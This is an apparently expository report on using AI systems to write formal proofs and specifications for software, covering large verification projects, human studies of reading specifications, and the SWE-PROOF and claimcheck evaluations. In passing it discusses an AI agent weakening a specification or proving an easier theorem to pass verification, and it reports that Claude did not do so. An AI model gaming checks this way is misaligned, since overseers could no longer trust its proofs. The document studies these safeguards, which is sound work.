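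A proof can fully establish that unread code meets its specification. *Finding bugs that frontier models miss*, from category.xyz, first proved that a model of some balance checks for a blockchain was sound, and found a mistake in the design before anyone had written the code. It later proved that the real C++ function is equivalent to the model.

Even when a proof about the source code is valid, the compiled program could misbehave. For example, C does not define the result of negating −2^31, so a compiler may treat that case as impossible and delete a later line that tests whether the absolute value came out negative. One solution is to use a compiler that has itself been proved correct, such as CompCert. The other is to prove the theorem about the machine code instead of the source. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, favours proving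 it about the machine code because the compiler no longer has to be trusted and the method works for programs in any language. This approach requires an exact model of the processor, and Leip notes that the x86 design used in most PCs and servers is considerably harder to model than RISC-V.

People can test the parts of the trusted base that they can't prove. *Keel* (2026) describes a checker, itself proved correct, for proofs that accompany small programs loaded into the Linux kernel. Its developers also tested the checker on about 64 million corrupted proofs. They explain that these tests can't add to their theorem but do check its assumption that the C code, once compiled with a real compiler and running in real memory, behaves as their model predicts. Keel's checker never crashed or leaked memory. The same inputs exposed five bugs in another project's checker, two of which had not been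 found any other way. Such tests sometimes find faults in software that a proof assumes is correct. For example, the blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reported a memory error in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that a verified compression library relied on.

### What proofs used to cost

Until recently, few projects had the resources to do any of this. The standard example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system) with about 8,700 lines of C. In 2009, its developers announced that they had proved the C code does what its specification requires. The proof took about 20 person-years, or one person-day for every two lines of C. According to the team's retrospective, which Langley cites, proving took about ten times as long as designing and writing the kernel, and the proof was more than 20 times as long as the code.

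AI systems have sharply reduced the time needed to write correctness proofs. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) provides the best like-for-like comparison. Its author used Claude to produce a 7,800-line correctness proof for part of a compiler in about 96 hours, after spending several months on a comparable proof by hand. This is a single case, and the author had already solved a similar problem, which presumably helped. The post lists other cases, including a 39,000-line proof about the programming language Move that took less than a month.

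### From fuzz tests to theorems

*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports the largest test so far, a collaboration between Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) describes formal verification up to then as too expensive for almost everyone. The study applied formal verification to 123 open-source libraries that other people had written, without first rewriting them in a language designed for proof.

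The researchers still had to specify what to prove about each library, and for this they reused existing fuzz tests. A fuzz test is a short program that accepts any string of bytes and passes it to some part of a library, such as the code that opens a compressed file. A fuzzer runs the test on huge numbers of semi-random inputs and reports any crash. All 123 libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continually runs such tests on open-source software. Each fuzz test implies the specification that the program should not crash on any input, but running the test checks only a sample of the possible inputs.

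Anthropic and Theorem turned the implied specification into an explicit theorem about the compiled test program. In outline, it reads:

*for every input smaller than 64 MB: the program, running on the modelled machine, exits normally.*

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), a normal exit means no crash, no memory-safety error (such as writing outside the memory set aside for some data) and no failed assertion. Assertions can make the theorem stronger. If a fuzz test compresses its input, decompresses it and asserts that the result matches the original, the theorem also covers that match.

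In a few weeks, Claude wrote proofs for 239 fuzz tests, and Rocq's checker accepted them. The proofs total about 180 million lines, which would take one person about 225 years of full-time work to read at the 400 lines an hour recommended for code review. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian technology news report, puts a typical proof at around 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines of proof per instruction.

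Trying to prove the theorems also exposed bugs, because a program that crashes on some input can't be proved never to crash. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including logic errors and memory errors. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, where certain inputs made the code write past the end of a block of memory. Anthropic notes that some of the bugs had gone undetected for years. These libraries were already among the more heavily tested open-source software, so the results are good evidence that proof catches bugs that random testing misses.

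The theorem is narrow, however. In this report's terms, "does not crash" is a weak specification, because a library that opened every image as a blank page would satisfy it unless an assertion in the fuzz test ruled that out. The seL4 proof covered everything the kernel's specification required, so the 20 person-years it took are not directly comparable to the few weeks spent on 123 libraries. The guarantee also covers only the parts of a library that a fuzz test reaches. EconoTimes reports that Claude could not prove some programs, and that Anthropic is publishing the specifications of those programs, along with the proofs for programs that needed no changes, and has invited others to check them.

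The modelled machine is simpler than most real ones. It has a RISC-V processor and a fixed amount of memory, runs a single thread (one sequence of instructions at a time), and responds to requests as Linux would. All the library code is built into the program in advance. So the theorem doesn't cover bugs that appear only when two threads interfere with each other, when a program loads library code while running, or when the hardware malfunctions. The proof also doesn't strictly apply to the copy of a library on an ordinary laptop. Most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, for which a different compiler produces different machine code, and some libraries include hand-written routines for particular processors. But many of the bugs the proof rules out would have been in the shared source code, so people using other processors benefit too.

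Two smaller experiments in the same study covered more than crashes. In one, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for the format. Conformance to the standard is much closer to a full specification than the absence of crashes, although someone first had to turn the standard's prose into formal statements.

In the other, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it conforms to a formal description of how CPython behaves. The researchers then ran over 1.7 million random programs through the new interpreter and CPython. The results agreed 99.95% of the time and differed on roughly 850 programs, all of them known edge cases according to OpenNET. Only these tests compared the interpreter with CPython itself, since the proof is about the formal description.

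### What people still have to read

Once the proofs have been checked, the reader still has to review the trusted base. For one of the 239 fuzz tests, that means the test program, the theorem statement and every definition it refers to, including the model of RISC-V and Linux. The reader should also look for added axioms and confirm that the proof is about the file in use, since recompiling with different settings can produce a different program. Much of this work can be reused. Once experts have examined the processor model, nobody has to examine it again for the next library, but each new component has its own specification to review.

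Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents proved security properties of libsignal, the code library behind the messaging app Signal, and includes a count of what is left to read. The properties go well beyond the absence of crashes. One of them, forward secrecy, means that someone who steals today's keys still can't read yesterday's messages. The theorems apply to unmodified machine code for ARM processors, the kind in most phones.

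An agent wrote the specifications under human guidance, and other agents then searched for proofs on their own. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's checker confirmed that it proved the approved specification, so an agent could not succeed by proving an easier theorem instead.

The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof. People have to trust the specifications and processor model that the proof rests on, which total about 26,000 lines, or one for every 250 lines of proof. Reading them at 400 lines an hour would take about 65 hours, if people can read formal specifications as quickly as code.

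## Can people tell what a formal specification allows?

Reading the specifications behind the libsignal proofs helps only if the reader notices what is wrong with them. Someone who doesn't read the code has to work out from the specification alone which behaviours it allows, including ones its writers didn't think of. Researchers have tested how well people do this, mostly on small puzzles.

### Rules for a game of capture the flag

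Many of the experiments use temporal logic, a family of notations for stating what must be true at which times. Two symbols do most of the work. G ("globally") means that something is true throughout a period, and F ("finally") means that it is true at least once during the period. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) quote a rule from earlier research on autonomous systems as a simple example of signal temporal logic, the variety that gives the paper its title. With the symbols slightly tidied, the rule is:

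*(A and B) or (not A and C), where*

*A = G from 470 to 491: z < 1.69*

*B = G from 473 to 490: v ≥ 3.31*

*C = F from 473 to 491: y < 10.54*

In plain English, the specification is "Either z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491 and v stays at 3.31 or more from time 473 to 490, or z does not stay below 1.69 the whole time and y is below 10.54 at least once from time 473 to 491." Even this version is easy to misread. A single moment at 1.69 or above is enough for z to "not stay below 1.69 the whole time", but the phrase can sound as if z has to stay high throughout.

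Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret formal specifications, but none had tested this on anyone except its own authors. They therefore ran a test with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. After a tutorial and some practice, each person judged 30 cases. Each case gave a starting position in a game of capture the flag and a specification for the blue team's robots, and participants judged whether every plan that obeyed the specification would win the game for blue. They could answer that the specification was valid, that it was invalid because some permitted plan would lose, or that it was invalid because no plan could obey it.

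People averaged 45%, although they earned money for each right answer. Random guessing among the three answers would score 33%, but half of the prepared cases were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%.

People tended to approve. When a rule was valid, they were right more often than wrong, and when it allowed blue to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped looking once they had thought of one winning plan. An invented rule for the same game shows how this could happen:

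*F from 0 to 30: blue is home with the flag, and G from 0 to 20: blue is clear of red.*

Most readers will picture a winning robot that fetches the flag, avoids red and gets home by step 15. But the rule also permits a robot that runs into red at step 25 and gets home at step 30, because the requirement to avoid red ends at step 20.

Siu and colleagues showed some of the rules as indented English text and others as decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but neither format led to significantly better scores than the raw formulas, so the unfamiliar symbols were not the main obstacle. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher on average. They were also very confident, and equally so whether they were right or wrong.

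Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in a follow-up also titled *STL*, tried to help readers by making them work through examples. In their simpler game, a blue robot has to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red one. The 55 participants each judged ten rules, this time with only "valid" and "invalid" as possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. A control group answered without drawing anything. A second group had to draw three winning routes that obeyed the rule before answering "valid", or one losing route that obeyed it before answering "invalid". A third group did the same, but software rejected any route that broke the rule.

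The control group scored 62%, and the groups that drew routes scored 66% without the software and 67% with it. These scores leave out eight people who gave up. The differences between groups were not significant, but with fewer than 20 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Drawing routes took nearly twice as long. Hurley and colleagues did not find that people did significantly worse on invalid rules, so the evidence for a bias towards approval is mixed even within temporal logic.

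The routes suggest why drawing them didn't help more. When a rule was invalid, people who wrongly approved it had usually drawn routes that obeyed it. They understood the rule well enough to find three winning routes, but those didn't show whether the rule also allowed a losing one. One participant imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and asked whether the rule would stop it from getting tagged, which is a better method and a good way to read any specification.

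### Common misreadings

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) looked for the specific mistakes people make in linear temporal logic, a related notation without clock times. The project began after a roboticist made an error while introducing the notation in a talk, and neither the speaker nor the audience, who knew some of the logic, noticed. Over two years, Greenman's team surveyed three classes of students, the largest of 90, and 29 researchers who had used the logic. Participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas, and judged whether a given sequence of states satisfied a formula.

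People made most of their errors when translating English into logic. They read formulas better than they wrote them, which is mildly encouraging for having AI systems write specifications that people read. But translating a formula into English is easier than finding everything it permits.

Misreading the word "until" is a typical mistake. Suppose a specification requires a robot's motor to be on until the robot reaches its destination. In English, this suggests that the motor then stops. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues explain in *Eventually, Understanding* that the logical "until" doesn't require the motor to stop, so a robot that arrives and leaves its motor running forever satisfies the formula. Someone who misreads "until" this way will approve a specification that allows more than they realize.

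People have similar problems with Z, an older specification notation based on sets and logic. In *Formal Specification Comprehension*, Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014) gave multiple-choice questions to 25 students near the end of a course on Z. The students correctly answered 89% of the questions about symbols and 79% of those about "if … then" statements, but only 66% when one such statement contained another. They did worst, at 63%, on operations whose precondition did not cover every situation. People reviewing a contract need this skill because they have to notice the cases it leaves open.

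Siu and colleagues also summarise experiments from the 1990s in which Vinter and others tested computer scientists trained in Z. Even they often reasoned as they would in everyday language, especially when a specification mentioned familiar real-world things. A short course helped people to read the notation but not to interpret it correctly, and years of experience predicted accuracy best. So a specification with well-chosen names may be pleasant to read and still mislead readers who rely on what they know about doors or bank accounts instead of on the formula.

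### Contracts for ordinary code

These puzzles differ from the reviewing the proposal calls for. A rule about a robot constrains a sequence of moves, whereas a simple contract relates one input to one output. Most of the capture-the-flag players had no training in formal methods, and most had no software for trying cases. A working engineer would know the product, could run the specification on examples and could ask an AI system for a second opinion. Engineers might therefore do much better, but they would also have to read specifications far longer than one formula.

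The closest evidence comes from *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals, each judged up to ten AI-written postconditions, shown alongside short functions and their descriptions. They approved 74% of the correct postconditions and 51% of the incorrect ones, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both kinds. If half of all postconditions were wrong, as in this study, about 41% of those that people approved would be wrong. More experienced programmers did no better.

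The largest gap was for a function that returns the distinct items two lists share, in sorted order. Its incorrect postcondition computed the expected answer by going through the first list and keeping each value that was also in the second list and occurred exactly once in the function's result. For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the function correctly returns a single 1, but the postcondition requires 1, 1. The postcondition sounds right, though, and only 10% of the people who saw it rejected it.

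The correct postcondition for the same function required the result to be sorted, to have no repeats, and to contain only items found in both lists. Of the people who saw it, 92% approved it. It is a weak specification, though, because a function that always returned an empty list would satisfy it. It still counted as correct because Kaufman and colleagues marked a postcondition incorrect only if it rejected a right answer, which is a less dangerous mistake than accepting a wrong one.

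The study's only evidence on whether programmers notice weak specifications is their ratings of how completely each correct postcondition captured what the function does. Postconditions that could catch more bugs tended to get higher ratings, but the correlation was only 0.18, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Kaufman and colleagues conclude that programmers can tell stronger specifications from weaker ones, but with a correlation that small, one reviewer's impression is poor protection against a weak specification. The programmers could also see the code, unlike readers under the proposal.

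Plain-English comments did not significantly improve accuracy, even when they exactly matched the postcondition. Comments that left out one of the postcondition's requirements led to lower accuracy than exact comments did, and they made people more confident than they were with no comment.

In a second study, ten developers thought aloud while they judged five postconditions each. In the easier ones, they could match each part with a phrase in the description, and one developer quickly saw that a requirement about integers was missing. When they relied on intuition, they were wrong in 7 of 12 cases. These results suggest writing specifications as a list of separate requirements in the same order as the description, though the study was too small to establish that this works.

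There is little evidence on how well people understand specifications in Lean and Dafny, two of the main languages for verified code. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) plans to compare how well people read the same five specifications in Lean and in another formal language, but says nobody has yet measured the benefit for readers. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) tested seven master's students on writing Dafny specifications, not on judging them. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students rated AI-written specifications for C code about as highly as the reference versions. These ratings record only the students' opinions of the specifications, and Kaufman and colleagues found that people's confidence had little to do with whether they were right.

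Careful reading can still catch mistakes that a proof misses. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a review of 300 problems specified in Lean. Each specification came with a second version of its postcondition that a computer can run to check whether an output is acceptable. A reviewer compared each Lean file with the problem's description, without help from an AI model. Of 14 known errors in the specifications, the review alone found nine. In all nine cases, Lean had already accepted a proof that the two versions agreed, because both contained the same mistake. The count can't show how many errors the reviewer missed.

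### Asking people about examples

If people are poor judges of formulas, software could ask them about concrete cases instead. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, built a system called TiCoder that does this. A programmer describes a function, and a language model writes several candidate programs and several tests. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate, then asks the programmer whether a particular test should pass. It prefers tests with a high score on this measure:

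*score = size of the smaller group ÷ size of the larger group,*

where the groups are the candidates that pass the test and those that fail it. An even split scores 1, and either answer then eliminates half of the candidates. A test that every candidate passes scores 0, because asking about it would eliminate nothing if the programmer approved it.

For example, one description called for a function that recognises two sequences of lowercase letters joined by an underscore. TiCoder might prompt the user to say whether "aa_bb_cc" should count. Someone who has never thought about three sequences can answer at once, and if the answer is no, TiCoder discards every candidate that accepts the string.

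In a small study, fifteen programmers each did three tasks in which they had to find the one correct program among five that a language model had written. They succeeded 40% of the time without TiCoder's questions. When TiCoder first asked them whether two tests should pass, they succeeded 84% of the time, and their average rating of the mental load fell from 45 to 28 out of 100. When they had to supply the expected outputs themselves, they succeeded 64% of the time, which was not significantly better than with no questions.

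People make mistakes about examples too. One task asked for the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. When the test gave 0 as the answer, everyone agreed, but when people supplied the answer themselves, half of them said 3, which led TiCoder to discard every correct program. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have accepted 3 if the test had given it, so a bias towards approval could affect examples as well as formulas.

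TiCoder chooses between programs, but the same idea works for specifications. Given two candidate specifications A and B, software looks for a case that exactly one of them accepts:

*(A and not B) or (B and not A).*

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) explains how to find a sequence that one formula allows and another forbids, for temporal logic over finite sequences. The method first tries a pool of short sequences. If none of these distinguishes the formulas, it can turn each formula into an automaton, a machine that reads a sequence step by step and accepts or rejects it. It then combines the two automata into one that accepts a sequence only when exactly one of the originals does. The user decides whether such a sequence should be allowed, and either answer rules out one formula. If the combined automaton accepts nothing, the formulas mean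 the same thing. For the two readings of "until", the method could produce a sequence in which a robot arrives with its motor still running, and the user would only have to say whether that is acceptable.

Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, tested this approach with a tool called PICK. It shows people cases where the candidates differ and drops a candidate after two answers against it. The main experiment used regular expressions, patterns that describe which strings of text to accept. A control group of 50 people chose from a list of four patterns or said that none was right. Two other groups of 50 used PICK, one with the list of patterns in view and one without. The table gives the share of people who reached the right answer.

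| What the pattern should accept | Read the patterns | PICK, patterns shown | PICK, patterns hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words of a's and b's with b in every even position | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Times on a 24-hour clock | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Valid calendar dates (none of the patterns was right) | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |

In the first problem, 19 people in the control group chose a pattern that accepts only words of even length. It wrongly rejects "aba", which has a b in its only even position. Thirteen people in the control group regularly used regular expressions, but none of them got both the first problem and the dates right. PICK made no significant difference for variable names, and it helped significantly for times only when the patterns were hidden. The control group had no tools, so the experiment does not show that PICK beats a programmer who writes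 a few tests.

PICK also worked for access-control rules, and it let people with almost no knowledge of temporal logic match the accuracy of those with training. According to the slides of *Eventually, Understanding*, those novices needed a median of 8 to 13 answers to choose among three to nine formulas. Hurley and colleagues had much less success with examples, probably because their participants had to invent the examples and could draw three that confirmed what they already believed. PICK chooses cases where the candidates give different results, and people only have to say what should happen.

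Reliably finding a case on which two specifications differ requires a notation in which a machine can always compare them. Lean and Dafny are too expressive for that, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of postconditions whether they mean the same thing. Software can still search for a case on which two postconditions differ, but failing to find one doesn't prove that they mean the same thing.

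Questions about differences also can't reveal a mistake that all the candidates share. Suppose an AI system writes four postconditions for sorting, and all four would let a program drop repeated items. Comparing them would not produce a question about dropped repeats. In the dates problem, the examples showed that every candidate was wrong, but about a third of the people using PICK still failed to reject them all.

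Some examples are too hard to judge. Fakhoury and colleagues mention a test that requires the 100th prime number, and few people could tell by looking whether a compressed file is correct. Other requirements don't show up in any single example. Forward secrecy in libsignal, for instance, is a claim about every possible attacker, and an example of one attacker failing is almost no evidence about the rest. To approve a property like that, someone still has to understand the general statement.

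## How often do AI-written specifications miss what was asked?

People who struggle to read formal specifications will rarely want to write them, so an AI system will usually write the specification from a request in ordinary language. Several groups have measured how often the specification differs from what the person asked for.

### Testing a specification with programs

A specification can be too weak or too strong. Write A for the set of programs that it accepts and W for the set that the person wants. Then the specification is

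*weak if some program is in A but not in W, and*

*too strong if some program is in W but not in A.*

A specification is faithful when A and W are the same. It can also be both too weak and too strong. Suppose someone specifies the absolute-value function with the postcondition "the result is greater than 0". This is too weak because a program that always returns 7 satisfies it. It is also too strong because it rules out the correct program, which returns 0 when x is 0. A precondition can also make a specification too weak. If the precondition limited x to positive numbers, a program that returned its input unchanged would satisfy the specification.

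A tester can show that a specification is too weak by finding a wrong program that the verifier accepts, or too strong by finding an input on which the output of a program known to be correct violates the specification. Showing that it is too strong is usually easier because one input is enough, while showing that it is too weak requires writing a wrong program and proving that it meets the specification. A search that finds nothing proves nothing in either case. Both tests also require knowing which programs are correct, and a new component may not have a correct program yet.

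### Five hundred real issues

The best evidence on real software comes from *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026), which attached formal specifications to 500 issues (bug reports or requests for changes) from 12 open-source Python projects. The issues came from SWE-bench Verified, an existing test of AI coding that includes the developers' own fix for each issue and a set of tests that the AI system never sees. Most of the fixes are small, and the median one adds four lines and removes two.

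An AI agent wrote each specification with access to the issue, the official fix, the buggy code and the hidden tests. It then rewrote both the fixed and buggy code in a language suited to proof. Where the fix called functions that it didn't change, the agent wrote axioms describing what those functions do, and tested the axioms by running the real functions on many inputs. Ma and colleagues repeated this for three verification systems: Nagini, which checks Python with added contracts; Velvet, which works inside Lean; and Lean itself.

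They then tried to break each specification. The fixed code had to pass verification and the buggy code had to fail it. Software also altered the fixed code one operator at a time, and most of the altered versions had to fail too. Other AI agents looked for an input on which the fixed code violated the specification, or wrote incorrect programs that might satisfy it. When an agent succeeded, the specification went back for revision. All 500 issues ended up with specifications that survived these tests. The specifications could still be wrong, because most of the attempts to break them came from language models and people inspected only some of the results.

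One of the issues concerns Matplotlib, a plotting library. A user complained that when a histogram was drawn in the "step" style, its density axis did not stretch to fit the whole plot. The fault lay in a function that computes the bounds of a shape from its corner points, because it worked from a simplified list that could leave out the highest one. The specification is about this function. For an empty list there must be no box. For any other list, the result must be four numbers, xmin, xmax, ymin and ymax, such that

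*every point (x, y) has xmin ≤ x ≤ xmax and ymin ≤ y ≤ ymax, and*

*some point has x = xmin, some point has x = xmax, some point has y = ymin, and some point has y = ymax.*

For the points (0, 0), (1, 5) and (2, 1), the right box runs from 0 to 2 across and from 0 to 5 upwards. If the simplified list leaves out (1, 5), the buggy code makes ymax 1, which breaks the first condition because 5 is greater than 1. The first condition alone would be weak, since a box from −1,000 to 1,000 in both directions also contains every point. The second condition rules out such a box by requiring each side to touch a point. But a specification that required four different points would reject the right box, because (0, 0) sets both xmin and ymin.

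This is a good specification, but it doesn't mention histograms. Whoever writes it must already have traced the complaint to the bounding-box function. Someone who knows only the complaint can understand every line and still not know whether the specification addresses the problem.

### What a correct specification is worth

Ma and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8, which is no longer Anthropic's strongest model. Given only the issue and the project's code, it wrote patches that passed the hidden tests for 85.0% of the issues. An AI auditor then looked for new tests that the official fix passed and Claude's patch failed. Only 58.2% of the issues had a patch that passed both the hidden tests and this audit.

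The difference of 26.8 points is nearly a third of the patches that had passed every test, or about 134 of 425. The paper describes it as about a quarter of those patches, but 26.8% is the share of all 500 issues. Some of the 134 may still be acceptable, because an issue often leaves some behaviour open, and a patch that differs from the official fix there is not necessarily wrong. Even so, the tests missed a lot, although they are widely used and were written by the projects' own developers.

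The next table shows how much different kinds of help improved the pass rate on the hidden tests. The rows with formal specifications show averages across the three verification systems.

| What Claude had besides the issue and the code | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.0% |
| A verifier, and instructions to write its own formal specification | 84.8% |
| The names of the functions and files to change | 88.2% |
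| A verifier and a correct formal specification | 95.1% |

A correct specification removed about two thirds of the failures. Part of the benefit came from showing Claude where the problem was, but the names of functions and files accounted for only 3.2 points of the 10.1-point improvement. A specification that Claude wrote itself didn't help, even though Claude could nearly always prove that working code met it.

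Claude also didn't cheat by weakening the specifications it received. In each of four runs with Nagini, at most 15 of 7,079 supplied clauses were missing.

Formality may not be why the specifications helped Claude write better patches, since a correct specification in structured English led to an even higher pass rate on the hidden tests, 97.8%. Ma and colleagues nonetheless conclude that only formal specifications close the gap left by tests. Under stricter checks, the pass rate fell by 17.8 points with the English specifications and by 0.9 points with the formal ones, but the two groups faced different checks. For the English group, an auditor looked for any difference from the official fix. For the formal group, a verifier checked the code against the specification, and AI judges confirmed that the patch matched the verified code. A patch could pass the second check and still differ from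 the official fix somewhere the specification doesn't cover, so the comparison overstates the advantage of formal specifications by an unknown amount.

### The missing parts

To find out why Claude's own specifications didn't help, Ma and colleagues tested them separately. Claude received an issue and the code, and had to write a specification and a program that met it. Three AI auditors then judged the result. They could run their own programs through the verifier and compare the axioms with the real functions. On average, 56% of the specifications passed, from 46.0% with Nagini to 61.4% with Lean.

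The average failure rates were as follows, and some specifications failed in more than one way:

| Fault | Share of specifications |
|---|---|
| Covers only part of the behaviour the issue requires | 42.5% |
| Rejects correct code | 13.1% |
| Accepts buggy code for a function it does cover | 3.9% |
| Has a precondition that excludes valid inputs | 3.1% |
| Relies on a false or improper axiom | 1.9% |

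The paper uses the word "faithfulness" only for the first row. A specification with this fault is weak because the code it doesn't cover can do anything. Claude specified too few functions, but the other kinds of weakness were rare, so when it did specify a function, it usually ruled out the wrong versions.

This result is awkward for people who plan to read specifications instead of code. Each line of such a specification may be correct, and each proof succeeds. The reader has to notice that a function is missing, but many issues, including the Matplotlib complaint, don't name the functions involved.

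Larger changes probably make this worse. Ma and colleagues also built specifications for SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of tasks whose official patches change about 146 lines on average instead of 14. The median issue is about 1,200 characters long in both sets, so a writer has to work out about ten times as much change from the same amount of explanation. For 22 of the 266 Python tasks, no contract could capture the change, mostly because the patch only renamed or moved code.

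In a second audit, the auditors examined specifications that Claude had written while fixing issues, but they did not see its patches. In the Nagini runs, patches failed the hidden tests 2.1% of the time when their specifications passed the audit and 22.3% of the time when their specifications failed it. Difficult issues may explain part of this difference, since they make both the specification and the patch harder to write, but checking the specification still gave the auditors some information about code they hadn't read.

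Across the three systems, about half of the specifications that accompanied successful patches also failed the audit. Claude had often fixed the whole problem, but its specification covered only part of it. The code was fine in those cases, but a proof that it met the specification was poor evidence that it fixed the whole problem.

### Translating specifications back into English

Ma and colleagues could look for flaws in their specifications by comparing them with the official fixes. Someone who asks for new software has only the request for comparison. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue in *claimcheck* that simply asking a language model whether the request and the specification match can lead to a wrong answer, because a model that has just read "sort a list" is biased towards reading the specification as a description of sorting.

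Their tool, also called claimcheck, uses two models. The first translates the specification into plain English without access to the request. The second, the judge, decides whether the translation and the request mean the same thing. In the main version, the judge has no access to the specification.

One test item is a routine called remove_front, which should remove the first element of an array *a* and return the rest as *c*. Its contract, in Dafny, requires *a* to have at least one element and guarantees

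*a[0..a.Length − 1] == c[..].*

The notation a[0..n] means the elements from position 0 up to but not including position n. If *a* is 5, 6, 7, its length is 3, so the contract requires *c* to be a[0..2], which is 5, 6. The person wanted 6, 7, which Dafny writes as a[1..]. The correct program therefore fails verification, while one that removes the wrong end passes. The mistake is easy to miss because a slice one element shorter than the array is roughly what a reader expects. The first model wrote that *c* contains everything except the last element, and the judge spotted the conflict with "front".

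To measure how well this works, Amster and colleagues assembled 3,234 pairs of requests and formal texts. Of these, 362 are Dafny contracts for small textbook programs. The rest are competition mathematics problems stated as theorems: 1,296 in Lean, 920 in Isabelle and 656 in Rocq. In some pairs, someone had deliberately changed the request or the formal text so that the two no longer matched. All 182 Dafny contracts in these faulty pairs still came with code that passed verification.

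If every altered text were faulty, a judge could score well just by noticing signs of editing. So 1,029 of the 1,854 faithful pairs contain a formal text that the researchers rewrote without changing its meaning, for example by adding "and true". The score averages the two kinds of success:

*score = (share of faithful pairs accepted + share of faulty pairs caught) ÷ 2.*

A judge that accepted everything would score 50%. The table gives the results with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the translator and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The "hints" are a list of harmless rewrites and common kinds of mismatch. Claimcheck's judge also receives this list.

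| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model compares request and formal text | 79.7% | 81.5% | 79.6% | 84.0% |
| The same, with hints | 83.2% | 85.3% | 83.0% | 88.9% |
| claimcheck, judge also sees the formal text | 84.8% | 87.2% | 83.5% | 91.7% |
| claimcheck | 87.9% | 91.3% | 88.0% | 93.1% |

By the same measure, the Python programmers in the study by Kaufman and colleagues scored about 62%, though on different material.

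Most of claimcheck's improvement came from accepting more of the faithful pairs. It caught slightly more faulty Dafny contracts than one model with hints did, but fewer faulty Lean statements, 88.4% compared with 95.9%. That's a bad trade for someone who relies on the specification alone, because a false alarm wastes some time, while a missed fault goes into use with a proof attached.

There is good evidence that the translator should not see the request. When Amster and colleagues showed it the request, the share of faulty pairs that claimcheck caught fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points. But the benefit of the whole method depends on the judge. They also tried three other judges, using the version of claimcheck in which the judge also sees the formal text. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, the score on Lean rose from 54.7% for one model alone to 82.2% with claimcheck. With the strongest judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash,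 one model with hints scored between 92.2% and 95.6%, and claimcheck came within a point of that in every language. With Sonnet, the main version of claimcheck did better than this one, so the main version might still help a strong judge a little, but Amster and colleagues did not test that.

These scores probably overstate how well all the methods work, because the texts are short and many of the faults are crude. In Isabelle, 92% of the faulty statements are the opposite of the right one. Real mistakes by AI systems may be harder to catch. Amster and colleagues cite an earlier project, Mathesis, that tried translating back on Lean statements written by a model and labelled by hand. Translating back did worse there than showing one model both texts.

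The most common fault in SWE-Proof would be even harder for a judge to detect. In the Matplotlib case, a correct translation of the specification would be "the result is the smallest box that contains every point", and the request was to make a histogram's axis fit. A judge would have to study the code to tell whether meeting that specification is enough to fulfill the request.

### If models do the judging

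Suppose an AI judge accepts 95% of good specifications and catches 95% of bad ones, roughly what Gemini achieved on the test items. If 56 of every 100 specifications are good, as in SWE-Proof, the judge accepts about 53 good ones and 2 bad ones. That makes 4% of the accepted specifications bad, compared with 44% of all the specifications. Real faults would be harder to catch, so 4% is optimistic, but an AI judge could plausibly do better than most human reviewers.

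That would make specifications more reliable but no easier for people to understand. If one model writes the specification, another writes the code and a third approves the match, a person may read only the original request. The case for leaving code unread was that people would understand the specification. Here they would be trusting a model's opinion of it, and proofs were supposed to replace that kind of trust. Like an AI code reviewer, the judge may also miss the same errors as the writer.

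When the judge is strong, the English translation may be valuable mainly because people can read it. But it's only useful if it's accurate, and a translator can leave out a requirement, as the comments that misled Kaufman's programmers did.

An AI judge can be more useful to the reader if it has to support its verdict with a concrete example. The auditors in SWE-Proof wrote programs and ran them through the verifier. When an auditor finds a bad program that the specification accepts, a person can look at what the program does and decide whether it really is bad, without reading any logic or trusting the auditor. When the auditor finds none, the person has to trust that it searched thoroughly.

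### Correct proofs of the wrong problem

Mathematicians had the same difficulty once AI systems began to solve open problems. In November 2025, Nguyễn (2025) reported on the Lean community's forum, in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, that Harmonic's AI system Aristotle had proved Erdős problem 124 in Lean without help. The problem is one of more than 1,100 by the mathematician Paul Erdős that Thomas Bloom has collected on a website. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that, before anyone got excited, someone who knew the problem should check that the formal statement was right.

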